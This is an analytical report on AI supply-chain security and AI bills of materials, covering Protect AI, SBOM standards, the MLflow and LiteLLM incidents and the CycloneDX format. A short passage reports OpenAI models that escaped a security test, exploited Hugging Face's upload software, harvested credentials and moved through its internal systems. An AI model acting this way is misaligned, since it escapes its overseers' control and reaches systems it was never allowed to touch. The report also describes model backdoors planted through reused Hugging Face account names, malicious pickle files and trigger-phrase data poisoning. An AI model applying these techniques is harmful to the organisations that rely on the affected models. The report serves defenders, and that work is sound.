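# Daryan Dehghanpisheh on AI Supply-Chain Security and the AI Bill of Materials

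## Who Dehghanpisheh is and what a software bill of materials does

Daryan Dehghanpisheh, a co-founder of the security company Protect AI, argues that an organisation should list the parts of its AI systems because it cannot secure parts it has never listed. This inventory is now usually called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

Organisations usually get most of those parts from elsewhere. They download a model that another company trained, adjust it with data they may have bought, and run it on free code libraries that strangers maintain. These, together with the tools, download sites and outside services involved, make up the AI supply chain. The idea of listing its contents comes from ordinary software, where security specialists have for some years promoted the software bill of materials (SBOM), a formal, machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on each other.

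### From Amazon to Palo Alto Networks

Dehghanpisheh, who signs as "D", came to the subject through customers. According to a speaker biography on Sched, a conference-schedule site, he previously led the AI and machine-learning solution architects worldwide at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. These engineers help customers design their systems. In a founding essay for Protect AI, Dehghanpisheh recalls the security concerns that the new company's first partners raised with its founders. All of them complained of poor oversight of their machine-learning pipelines (the steps from raw data to working model), some raised regulation, and two brought up deliberate manipulation of models.

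The other founders were Ian Swanson, the chief executive, who had run worldwide sales strategy for AI at AWS, and Badar Ahmed, an engineer from a data-science company that Swanson had sold to Oracle. Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023), an investor's announcement, dates the company to 2022. Protect AI's *Posts by Daryan Dehghanpisheh* lists six posts in all, the essay first, under 21 October 2022. (The essay mentions the release of ChatGPT, which came at the end of November, so someone must have revised it.)

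In the essay, Dehghanpisheh argues that even the most advanced machine-learning companies "don't keep detailed inventory lists" of what goes into their code, and that their security scanners miss things because nobody has adapted them to machine-learning tools. He blames both security vendors, who lack expertise in machine learning, and the companies that sell machine-learning platforms, who assume the security vendors will deal with the problem. His evidence is conversation with "hundreds of customers", which is a reasonable basis for suspecting a problem, but he offers no survey or count.

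Dehghanpisheh calls his solution MLSecOps, a term that builds on earlier names for software practices. DevOps combines writing software with running it, and DevSecOps adds security checks at every stage. MLOps is the routine work of deploying and maintaining machine learning models, and MLSecOps adds security to that work. In SC Media's *MLSecOps*, Diana Kelley, Protect AI's chief information security officer, says this needs a separate discipline because developers keep retraining models on new data, so an attacker who can tamper with the data can corrupt a model without touching its code. Protect AI promoted the term through a website and *The MLSecOps Podcast*. Dehghanpisheh hosted some of the podcast's episodes, including one with a guest host from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

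Protect AI also had a commercial interest in AIBOMs. In a July 2023 press release, the company announced $35 million in new funding and described its platform, AI Radar, which automatically generated and updated a "machine learning bill of materials", its name for an AIBOM. The release repeats the essay's claim about missing inventories almost word for word. Swanson made a similar pitch in VentureBeat's *Protect AI raises $35M*, saying that companies assemble AI applications from open-source libraries, other people's models and third-party datasets, and that AI Radar would keep an unalterable record of them all.

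Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large US cybersecurity company, announced on 28 April 2025 that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. AIM Research's *AI Has to Be Secured by Design Says Palo Alto CEO* puts the price at over $500 million. When the deal closed on 22 July, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said that it would build the technology into Prisma AIRS, its own AI security platform, with Swanson as a vice president for the product. Dehghanpisheh also joined the company. 4YFN's *Daryan Dehghanpisheh*, a conference speaker page from early 2026, lists him as head of its go-to-market team for AI security, which plans how to sell it. He may have moved since, because by July 2026 Palo Alto Networks' *Hoseb Dermanillian* listed another executive as the leader of that strategy.

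Palo Alto Networks, the new owner, has kept the product and continues to make the same argument. Its *What Is an AI-BOM (AI Bill of Materials)?* is a guide for prospective customers, and its *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?* states the thesis: "You cannot protect what you cannot inventory."

Dehghanpisheh has spent these years selling the remedy for the problem he describes. He may well be right about the problem, but his claims should be checked, especially about how much protection it requires. People with no such product to sell support the general point. In CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the agency and 17 partner bodies from around the world call untracked software a significant threat, including to critical infrastructure. Moyle (2024), a security chief who buys such tools, admits in *Are AI BOMs the Future?* that he and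 his peers are "nearly blind" to the AI engineering inside their own organisations. The more specific claims, that even the best companies keep no full inventory and that existing scanners cannot fill the gap, rest in these sources mainly on Protect AI's word.

### What an SBOM contains

Moyle compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on packaged food. Someone with a nut allergy needs to know whether biscuits contain nuts, not how the factory makes them. CISA uses the same comparison and adds that the list is nested, because a component has subcomponents, which have subcomponents of their own.

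Take an imaginary payroll program, PayrollApp, that uses a free library called Log4j to keep its records of errors and events. The entry for that library might look like this:

```
Component:   log4j-core
Version:     2.14.1
Supplier:    Apache Software Foundation
Identifier:  pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1
Dependency:  PayrollApp 3.2 requires this component
```

A real SBOM may hold hundreds of such entries. The first two lines are for both people and software. The identifier is most important for software, which uses it to look the component up in a database of known flaws. A name alone would not be enough, because different producers use the same names. The last line links the library to the program that needs it, and a tool can use many such lines to draw the whole dependency tree.

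CISA's 2026 standard, which replaces one from 2021, has 17 fields. Eight describe each component, and nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with what tool. The standard renames "supplier" to "component producer" because people disagreed about whether a company that only distributes a library counts as its supplier. It also adds a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. If someone changes the file but not its name or version, its hash will no longer match the one in the SBOM.

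A bigger change is that the new standard also covers the components of components, whereas the 2021 standard required only the top layer, the components that a program uses directly. Suppose PayrollApp didn't use Log4j directly but included a purchased report generator that did. A one-layer list would show the report generator but not Log4j.

Completeness matters because CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect a program if its SBOM does not list the flawed component. An incomplete list could make that conclusion wrong, so SBOM authors must mark any gap and state whether they do not know the missing information or are withholding it.

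Moyle wrote in 2024 that outside regulated industries, such as medical devices, SBOMs probably played no part in most security programmes because they were too much trouble to create and manage. CISA reports growing adoption and much better tools since 2021, but gives no figures.

### Log4j and SolarWinds

Dehghanpisheh's essay cites two events from ordinary software as warnings for AI. He treats both as supply-chain exploits, but they differ in a way that matters a good deal for his remedy.

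The flaw in Log4j was an accident. The library's volunteer developers had left in a feature that made it possible. If an attacker got a program to record a specially written line of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login box, the program would fetch the attacker's code from the internet and run it. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the library was already inside an enormous number of products. A newer version fixed the flaw, but it was hard to know where to install it.

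In Moyle's account, an organisation first had to find out whether its own programmers used Log4j. It then had to ask the suppliers of every program it had bought or downloaded, who could not answer until they had questioned their own suppliers, and so on down the chain. With an SBOM for each program, the owner can search the lists for the library and its affected versions, which CISA says makes the response significantly faster. But a program may contain the library without using the dangerous part, so CISA also recommends security advisories in which producers state whether a flaw affects their product.

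Intruders sabotaged Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations used to monitor their networks, in an attack that came to light in 2020. They broke into the system where SolarWinds built Orion and added a backdoor to its updates. Customers, including several US government agencies, installed the updates because they came from a supplier they trusted and carried its valid digital signature.

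An SBOM would have done little to stop this. It would have listed Orion with the correct version and producer. The hash would also have matched, since SolarWinds would have computed it from the file that the intruders had already altered. The list would have helped only after someone had discovered the attack, by showing which machines ran the bad versions.

Dehghanpisheh mostly uses Log4j as his analogy. He writes that without inventories, finding a similar flaw in machine learning would be "difficult, if not impossible" with the usual security products. The analogy is sound for that purpose. To catch an AI version of the SolarWinds attack, in which a trusted source ships a model with something harmful inside, the owner would need to have the component inspected as well as listed. Protect AI seems to have understood this, since AI Radar came with scanners that searched models for malicious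 code.

### How an organisation assembles an AI system

Imagine an insurer that wants software to sort incoming letters into claims, complaints and everything else.

Its developers begin by downloading a base model, which has already been trained on a large amount of general text. They get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can share models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. The download is essentially a large file of numbers, the model's weights, with some code and whatever description the publisher chose to write. The developers depend on outsiders for the model and the hub, and indirectly for the data and code the publisher used and any earlier model the publisher started from. Moyle cites a Hugging Face executive's 2023 figure of more than a million model downloads a day, and says that organisations often run what they download without checking where it came from or scanning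 it.

Next the developers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. The insurer can use its own letters, but it may not have enough of them, or anyone to label them, so it buys a dataset or hires a contractor. The result is a new model that exists nowhere else, so no public database of flaws will have an entry for it. If researchers later find something wrong with the base model or the purchased data, the insurer can link the problem to its own system only through provenance, the record of where a model or dataset came from and who changed it.

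The insurer's staff will write very little of the code this work needs. They use a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, free software that does the mathematics of training, plus dozens of smaller packages. They probably work in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with notes and results and that data scientists like to share. Dehghanpisheh singles out notebooks as the place where almost every machine-learning project starts, and where importing a bad package is enough to let an attacker's code run. The framework, the packages and the notebook software come from outside the company, as does any notebook a developer borrows from a stranger.

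Finally the insurer deploys the model, usually on rented cloud servers, with more outside tools to store its versions and serve its answers. Some companies skip the earlier steps and send their letters over the internet to a model that another firm runs. They then have no file to fingerprint, and the provider can change the model at any time. CISA acknowledges that cloud software in general changes so often that a new SBOM for each version could overwhelm both provider and customer. An insurer that retrains its own model every month has a milder form of this problem, because each retrained version needs a new list.

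An ordinary SBOM suits this system's framework and packages, which are software. But it may omit the purchased dataset, because CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. The insurer could therefore fully meet the 2026 standard and still have no written record that the data, which partly determines its model's behaviour, came from someone else.

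## The case that the AI supply chain is a major attack surface

An attack surface is everything in a system that an outsider can reach and try to abuse. In *AI Zero Days*, the founding essay for Protect AI, Dehghanpisheh argues that the parts companies take from elsewhere to build AI give them a large attack surface. A "zero day" is normally a flaw that the software's maker has only just learned about and has had no time to fix. Protect AI uses "AI zero day" more loosely, for vulnerabilities anywhere in the machine-learning supply chain, including some that already have a fix.

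### The argument in the essay

The essay is partly a company announcement, and Dehghanpisheh does not set out the steps in order. They come to this:

1. Companies build AI on shared open-source parts, such as the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow.
2. Even the most advanced of these companies keep no detailed inventory of the parts.
3. Their security scanners have blind spots for machine-learning tools.
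4. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers do not yet put security at the front of their work, as most application developers now do.
5. So if a shared part had a flaw like the one in Log4j, a company would struggle to find out where it was exposed.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. A company without a list has to search, and its search tools do not identify what they scan. Step 4 explains why the people closest to the problem would not notice it either. All three steps are based on what customers told the founders, and customers who talk to a security start-up are not a random sample of companies.

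Dehghanpisheh's main example is a bad package that a user imports into a Jupyter notebook. The package could plant code in every model trained on that machine, and those models could leak whatever data people later send them. He contrasts this with an attack on a web application, which usually requires finding a particular entry point.

The first half of this applies to any Python program, since importing a bad package runs its code. The second half is more specific to AI, because a model can spread the harm to people who never opened the notebook.

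Even if every step is true, it follows only that a flaw would be hard to find, not that attackers would look for one.

### The MLflow flaw

By March 2023 Dehghanpisheh had a real case, a flaw in MLflow. Data scientists use MLflow, a free program created by the software company Databricks, to record experiments, store versions of a model and put the finished one into use. In Protect AI's *AIØD*, his post on the flaw, Dehghanpisheh says MLflow has over 13 million downloads a month and names Intel, Siemens and H&M among its users.

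MLflow runs as a server that hands out files on request. It did not properly check which files a request could reach, so an outsider could request the models as well as files unrelated to MLflow, which might include login keys for other machines and the company's cloud credentials. MLflow also required no login by default, as Constantin reported in *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, so anyone who could connect to the server could try this.

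The flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in OSV's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (*CVE-2023-1177*, 2023). It affects every version before 2.2.1, and version 2.2.2 closed a related hole. The maintainers responded quickly, but their first fix was incomplete. Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) reports that by June researchers had found two ways round it, which version 2.2.3 closed.

The case partly supports the claim about scanners. Nmap and Nessus, which security teams use to see what is running on their networks, could not identify MLflow or its version on a server. But this blind spot was fairly easy to work around. Dehghanpisheh's post suggests running an ordinary Nmap scan and searching the results for MLflow's name, and Protect AI sent Nmap the missing identification data. The claim is stronger for a library buried inside another program, as Log4j was, because a network scan does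 not show it.

The case offers only weak evidence of harm. Protect AI's scan found more than 800 organisations with MLflow servers open to the internet, including some in the Fortune 500, but Dehghanpisheh does not say how many ran a vulnerable version or name any victims. In February 2025 OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-1177* still listed the exploitation status as "poc", for proof of concept, meaning somebody had shown how to use the flaw but there was no record of real attacks.

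Attackers did eventually exploit MLflow. In February 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described another failure to check file paths, which attackers could again exploit without logging in. In August, CISA added a different MLflow flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, as Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. That flaw affected versions before 3.15.0.

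### Why an attacker might prefer the supplier

Dehghanpisheh gave a reason why attackers would make the effort in *Evaluating Real-World Adversarial ML Attack Risks and Effective Management* (2023), an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast he hosted with Badar Ahmed. The guests, Edward Raff and Drew Farris of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, came to discuss attacks that fool a working model with a slightly altered input. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that other design choices may deal with this risk without the drawbacks of hardening the model.

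Raff imagined a worse attack, in which someone corrupts a widely used large language model. These models are so expensive to train that many people will end up using the same few, so corrupting one would reach everyone downstream. In a clip replayed in The MLSecOps Podcast's *Season 2 Finale*, Dehghanpisheh replied that such an attack has a "massive ROI" (return on investment) and is far more likely than an attempt on a single endpoint. Ahmed said that poisoning Llama 2, a widely used model from Meta, would be catastrophic. Farris gave the example of a coding model that had learned to write exploitable code.

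An attacker who fools the insurer's letter-sorting model may get one false claim through, but has to start again with the next insurer. Corrupting the base model is hard, but the attacker only has to do it once, however many companies download the model.

This is a good argument about motive, but it leaves out some of the attacker's difficulties. More people watch a popular component, so tampering may not last long. The harmful behaviour may not survive each customer's fine-tuning, and the attacker still needs a way to profit from systems they have never seen. Raff was also talking about the future, and nobody in the exchange named a case of this happening to a model.

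The evidence since then is easy to overstate because writers often conflate weaknesses researchers have demonstrated, harmful files people have uploaded, and harm victims have confirmed.

### Demonstrated weaknesses

Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which employs Dehghanpisheh and sells protection against AI supply-chain attacks. The team found a weakness in how people refer to models on Hugging Face and called it Model Namespace Reuse. A model's name there combines the author's account name and the model's title. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the same title. Programs that download the model by name will then get the new one.

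A transfer of ownership can make this harder to notice. Suppose the insurer's base model came from a start-up, which a larger firm then bought, moving the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the insurer's software keeps working. If the buyer then deletes the start-up's account and a stranger registers its name, Hugging Face serves the stranger's upload instead of following the redirect. The insurer has no reason to check because it sees no interruption.

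Unit 42 tested the idea on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. The researchers found that both offered models whose author accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a backdoor. When the service deployed the model, they gained access to the machine running it. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's they describe the access as a first foothold in the user's cloud environment. They removed the backdoors afterwards.

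Unit 42 searched public code on GitHub and found "thousands" of projects that referred to names someone could claim, though it gives no exact number. After hearing of the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for orphaned models and now blocks their deployment. The researchers report no criminal use of the technique.

The simplest defence is to pin the model, which means requesting one exact version by its fingerprint so that the software will not accept a substitute. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel checked how many developers do this. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's software to load models or data, and they used a program to check whether the code pinned the version.

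| Result | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partially safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

This survey supports Dehghanpisheh's view of developers' habits better than anything in the essay. Hinds and Kammel rely on counts rather than customers' impressions, and they publish their method and tools. But "unsafe" here means only that the code would accept a changed model. Somebody would still have to take over the publisher's account or name to change the model. The survey also covers public code, and a company may be stricter with the systems it runs for customers.

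### Malicious uploads

Some people have tried to distribute harmful models, which is possible partly because of how some model files work. Pickle, a common format from the programming language Python, stores objects together with instructions for rebuilding them. The computer follows those instructions when it loads the file, and they can include commands unrelated to the model. Hawkins and Thompson point out in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* that this happens wherever somebody loads the model, in training or in daily use. A file that holds only numbers contains no commands for the computer to follow. Some models also come with separate program files, which the user may agree to run without reading.

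Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes findings from a scan of more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face. Several accounts imitated well-known organisations, including Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, and some hosted malicious code. One model, under the name of the retailer Alshaya, sent settings from the user's machine, which often include passwords for other services, to an outside server. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged it. Protect AI sells the product it used to find these, and doesn't report what share of the models were malicious or how many people loaded the malicious ones. Hawkins and Thompson, who work for IBM, mention another case, in which more than 100 Hugging Face models gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

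Download counts do not reliably measure how many people such uploads reach. In May 2026 an account posing as OpenAI published a copy of an OpenAI model with password-stealing software attached. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the upload reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, another AI security company, thinks the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the upload, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer does not say how many people ran the software.

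### Confirmed victims

The clearest case of harm is an attack on LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services such as OpenAI's. In March 2026 attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. They then released versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

The releases were available for about two and a half hours on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in that time and calculates from the library's normal traffic that 40 to 50% of installations were taking the latest version. That is a poor record, though apparently a better one than Hinds and Kammel found for models. The library's popularity spread the attack but also helped to end it, because thirteen users reported the malware, the first of them 79 minutes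 after it appeared.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was the first company to confirm a breach. It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The criminal group Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and unconfirmed reports suggested this included customers' datasets. If so, the damage spread from a library to a data supplier and then to the companies that train the models, much as Dehghanpisheh would predict.

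*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security firm SOCRadar, estimates that the campaign exposed more than 2,500 organisations, but warns that this is not a count of confirmed victims. It says 95% of them were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared, which suggests that most of the exposure came from earlier stages of the campaign. The attackers also tampered with telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services. They seem to have wanted credentials from anyone, and LiteLLM was one convenient way to get them. The attack shows that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software, but it involved no corrupted model.

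An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved machine learning more directly. It began when a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder turned out to be a set of OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains.

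Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials but reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Attackers therefore broke into the hub itself, but as far as anyone has found, they did not cause the much larger harm of corrupting the models that everybody downloads.

### How supply-chain attacks compare with other risks

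Surveys of breached companies give some idea of how common such harm is. IBM, which also sells security products, publishes the best-known one. In the 2026 edition, more than 20% of the 602 breached organisations studied reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications (IBM, 2026), up from 13% the previous year. Since everyone in the 2026 sample had suffered a breach, the rate among companies in general must be lower.

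Whether the supply chain is blamed for AI incidents depends on how they are labelled. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the most common AI incidents "occurred in the AI supply chain", through compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data). ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* puts their share at 30%. In 2026 almost the same category came to 27%, level with badly configured cloud systems, but IBM called both "weaknesses in surrounding systems". Neither year's published figures separate out poisoned models or bad downloads from a hub, the cases that would best test Dehghanpisheh's argument.

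IBM's reading of the new data somewhat contradicts Dehghanpisheh's argument. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI bought from vendors, and concludes that the main problem is how organisations manage these systems once they are in use. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on who could use the AI. Comparing open-source and vendor AI is only a rough test, because vendors build on open-source parts too.

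The most expensive incidents involved other kinds of attack. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, cost an average of $6.07 million. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads, cost $5.89 million. An organisation could know the origin of every component and still suffer either attack. Across all data breaches, phishing was the most common way in for the fourth year running, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

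Hawkins and Thompson also focus on stolen credentials. They show that an attacker who tricks a data scientist into giving up a login, or finds a key left in public code, can enter the platform where a company builds its models. The attacker can then copy the models or poison the training data without corrupting any outside component.

Credential theft is hard to rank against supply-chain attacks because each leads to the other. The LiteLLM attackers needed a stolen credential to publish their malware, which was designed to steal more credentials. PyPI's staff describe a cycle in which attackers use keys stolen from one developer's machine to corrupt the next package.

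## What an AI bill of materials would record and what it would miss

Dehghanpisheh presented his remedy in a short talk at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large annual security event, and in a Protect AI blog post, *Securing the AI Future*. An archived author page on the company's site lists the post under his name. This report's account of the talk comes from the company's summary, *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)*, so the wording may not be his.

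### The proposal

According to the summary, an AIBOM should cover:

- the models and data a system depends on, and where the training data came from
- licences that could cause legal trouble
- the pipelines that build and run the system
- vulnerabilities, both "known and unknown"

The last item promises too much, since nobody can write down a flaw that nobody has found.

In the post, Dehghanpisheh adds that an AIBOM needs continuous updates because AI models keep changing. Protect AI's summary also calls for continuous updates. Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the software-security group SAFECode, says developers should make a new list after preparing the data, after training, at deployment, and whenever the model, its data or its dependencies change.

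The post's slogan is that organisations must "see, know, and manage" all their AI. Dehghanpisheh doesn't define the three verbs, but they probably mean that a company should find out which AI systems it has, learn what they contain, and act on what it learns. An AIBOM mainly helps with learning what the systems contain. A company would still have to search for systems that staff set up without telling anyone, and it would need people and other tools to act on what it learns. For example, the post assigns the job of blocking unsafe models to a separate product, Guardian.

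### The seven stages of an attack

Dehghanpisheh also matches the AIBOM to the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of intrusions from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The company's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes seven steps that attackers must complete to reach their goal, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking one of them. Dehghanpisheh claims the inventory is useful at every step. The last column below is an assessment of those claims.

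| Stage | What the attacker does | Use claimed for the AIBOM | How far a list goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Review known flaws in likely targets | A long way |
| Weaponization | Prepares the attack | Find weaknesses that crafted inputs could exploit | Not far without testing the model |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the target | Place safeguards where data enters | Shows where to put them |
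| Exploitation | Triggers the weakness | Design input checks and anomaly detection | Not far, because these must run live |
| Installation | Plants lasting code | Spot unauthorised changes to dependencies | A long way, if someone compares hashes |
| Command and control | Directs the planted code remotely | Check how the model communicates | Not far without network monitoring |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages things | Design safeguards against unauthorised actions | Mostly helps to measure the damage afterwards |

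The claims are most convincing for reconnaissance and installation, where the defender largely needs to know which components the system should contain. To stop exploitation, a security team that knows a model's architecture perfectly may still need a program that inspects each input as it arrives. An attacker who steals the inventory also learns some of what reconnaissance would otherwise have to uncover. The post gives no example of an AIBOM stopping an attack at any stage.

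### How CycloneDX records a model

These lists need a common format so that software can search them. One of the main formats is CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. Its chief rival is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two as comparable in their core abilities. Moyle notes that OWASP added support for machine learning to CycloneDX in version 1.5, which came out in June 2023. That was almost a year before the talk in which, according to Protect AI, Dehghanpisheh "introduced" the AIBOM. The current version of CycloneDX, 1.7, became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

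Suppose that a bank downloads a language model called text-base from a hub and fine-tunes it to flag suspicious payment messages. The bank and everything it uses here are invented. A shortened entry for its model, based on the sample in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "payment-flagger",
  "version": "2.1",
  "pedigree": {
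    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "group": "smallco",
      "name": "text-base",
      "version": "a41f9c2",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b3c...e07d" }]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-classification",
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "labelled-payments-v3" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The "pedigree" section names the model the bank started from and gives the hash of the downloaded file. The "datasets" line points to a separate entry that gives the training data's publisher and location. A full entry can also describe the model's performance, known limitations and ethical risks.

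The exact labels in an AI bill of materials matter because software has to recognise them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a template that labels its model "ai-model", which is not an official CycloneDX type. A tool that searches for "machine-learning-model" would miss it.

### Three events at the bank

The bank's whole inventory might come to this, with a hash for each item:

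| Component | Version | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| payment-flagger | 2.1 | The bank, which trained it from text-base |
| text-base | a41f9c2 | smallco's account on a model hub |
| labelled-payments | 3 | DataCo, which sold it to the bank |
| fastserve, a library that runs the model | 1.8.0 | A public package index |
| tokenlib, a library inside fastserve | 0.9.1 | The same index |

Researchers announce a dangerous flaw in every version of tokenlib before 0.9.4. Nobody at the bank chose tokenlib or remembers that fastserve contains it, but a search of the inventory finds it in seconds. The staff can then install a fixed version. This is the same problem as Log4j, and an ordinary SBOM would have worked just as well if it listed its components' own components.

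The start-up smallco deletes its hub account. A stranger registers the same account name and uploads an altered version of text-base, as in the Model Namespace Reuse attack. The bank retrains payment-flagger every month with a script that downloads text-base by name, so the next run fetches the stranger's file.

If the inventory recorded only the name, it would still look correct. If it also recorded the hash, the script could compare the new file's hash with the recorded one and stop if they differed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends this check for all AI files. But somebody has to build the check into the script. The recorded hash also has to be that of the original download. Fine-tuning changes the model's numbers, so the hash of payment-flagger itself would not match anything on the hub.

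**Poisoned data.** A dishonest worker at DataCo labels every message that contains a certain phrase as harmless. The bank's model learns to let such messages through, and the worker's accomplices use the phrase in their transfers. Every line of the inventory is still accurate, and the dataset's hash matches because the worker altered the data before the bank bought it.

The inventory becomes useful only when someone identifies the bad data, perhaps an analyst looking into missed fraud. The bank can then search for version 3 of labelled-payments and find payment-flagger 2.1 and, in another department's inventory, a model for sorting complaints. If the bank has kept its older inventories, they may show that payment-flagger 2.0 used an earlier, clean version of the data. The bank could return to that model while it trains a new one.

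Omar Khawaja, a guest on The MLSecOps Podcast, describes a similar investigation. When a model suddenly misbehaves, its owner needs to know which version of the data it was trained on. Without a record of that version, the owner cannot tell whether the cause is poisoning, poor data, or something unrelated to the data. To catch the poisoning earlier, the bank would have had to inspect the data or test the model for hidden triggers. MITRE recommends both, as separate measures.

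### How complete the lists are

The bank knew which data it had bought, but it probably knows much less about the data used to train text-base, because few publishers disclose it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked the machine-readable fields for 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found that publishers had named a training dataset for only 7.1% of them and a base model for 29.6%. If someone had poisoned text-base's training data, the bank would probably have no entry to search for.

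Popular models are somewhat better documented. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's public page, turns it into a CycloneDX file and scores the file for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was under 69. Even these scores overstate completeness, because 20 of the points are for basics such as the format's name and a serial number, which every file had.

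| Information in the generated AIBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Performance metrics | 0% |

Nearly every file had a description, but all except 211 of these descriptions were only placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues therefore warn users not to assume an AIBOM is complete just because it exists. The fields they counted don't include a file hash, so even a perfect score would not show whether an AIBOM could help with a change of owner.

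The generator probably causes some of the gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models, and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics. The samples differ, but the difference between over 90% and zero suggests that the generator often misses what publishers have written. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect their results. Better tools could fix those gaps, but not the missing datasets.

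One such tool, *AIGen* (2026), draws on the records that developers' tools keep during training and uses a language model to help write the AIBOM. This should capture details that never appear on a public page. The language model also introduces a new risk, because it may fill gaps with plausible but wrong information. AIGen's developers have not yet tested it in a company.

### The US Army's plan

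The US Army tried to get this information directly from its suppliers. It wanted AIBOMs for Project Linchpin, its programme for developing and deploying AI in intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. Its plan called for an SBOM, a description of the model and its training data, and a history of where that data came from.

In December 2023 the US Army asked companies for advice on developing AIBOM tools. The security firm Trail of Bits replied in *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, which called AIBOMs a natural extension of existing lists but raised several objections.

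Trail of Bits mainly objected that a fixed record cannot capture everything that happens in training. For example, an attacker can corrupt a model by controlling the order of its training examples. The dataset's entry would look normal because the examples themselves would be unchanged. Trail of Bits still recommended that the Army use the record, with added details of how people labelled and processed the data, alongside data cleaning, anomaly detection and checks on the training environment.

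The firm also complained that the plan left out specialised hardware, such as graphics chips that may leak data, and models that a company uses over the internet. The current CycloneDX standard partly answers this complaint by covering both hardware and services. But an entry for a hosted model can contain only what the provider reveals, and the provider controls the stages at which the data would have to be recorded.

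The list also has to be compared with a record of known flaws. The bank could search for tokenlib because researchers had published which versions were dangerous. Trail of Bits found no good equivalent for flaws in models and training data, and said existing proposals did not clearly define such a flaw. The firm also thought practical tools for tracing data automatically were still years away.

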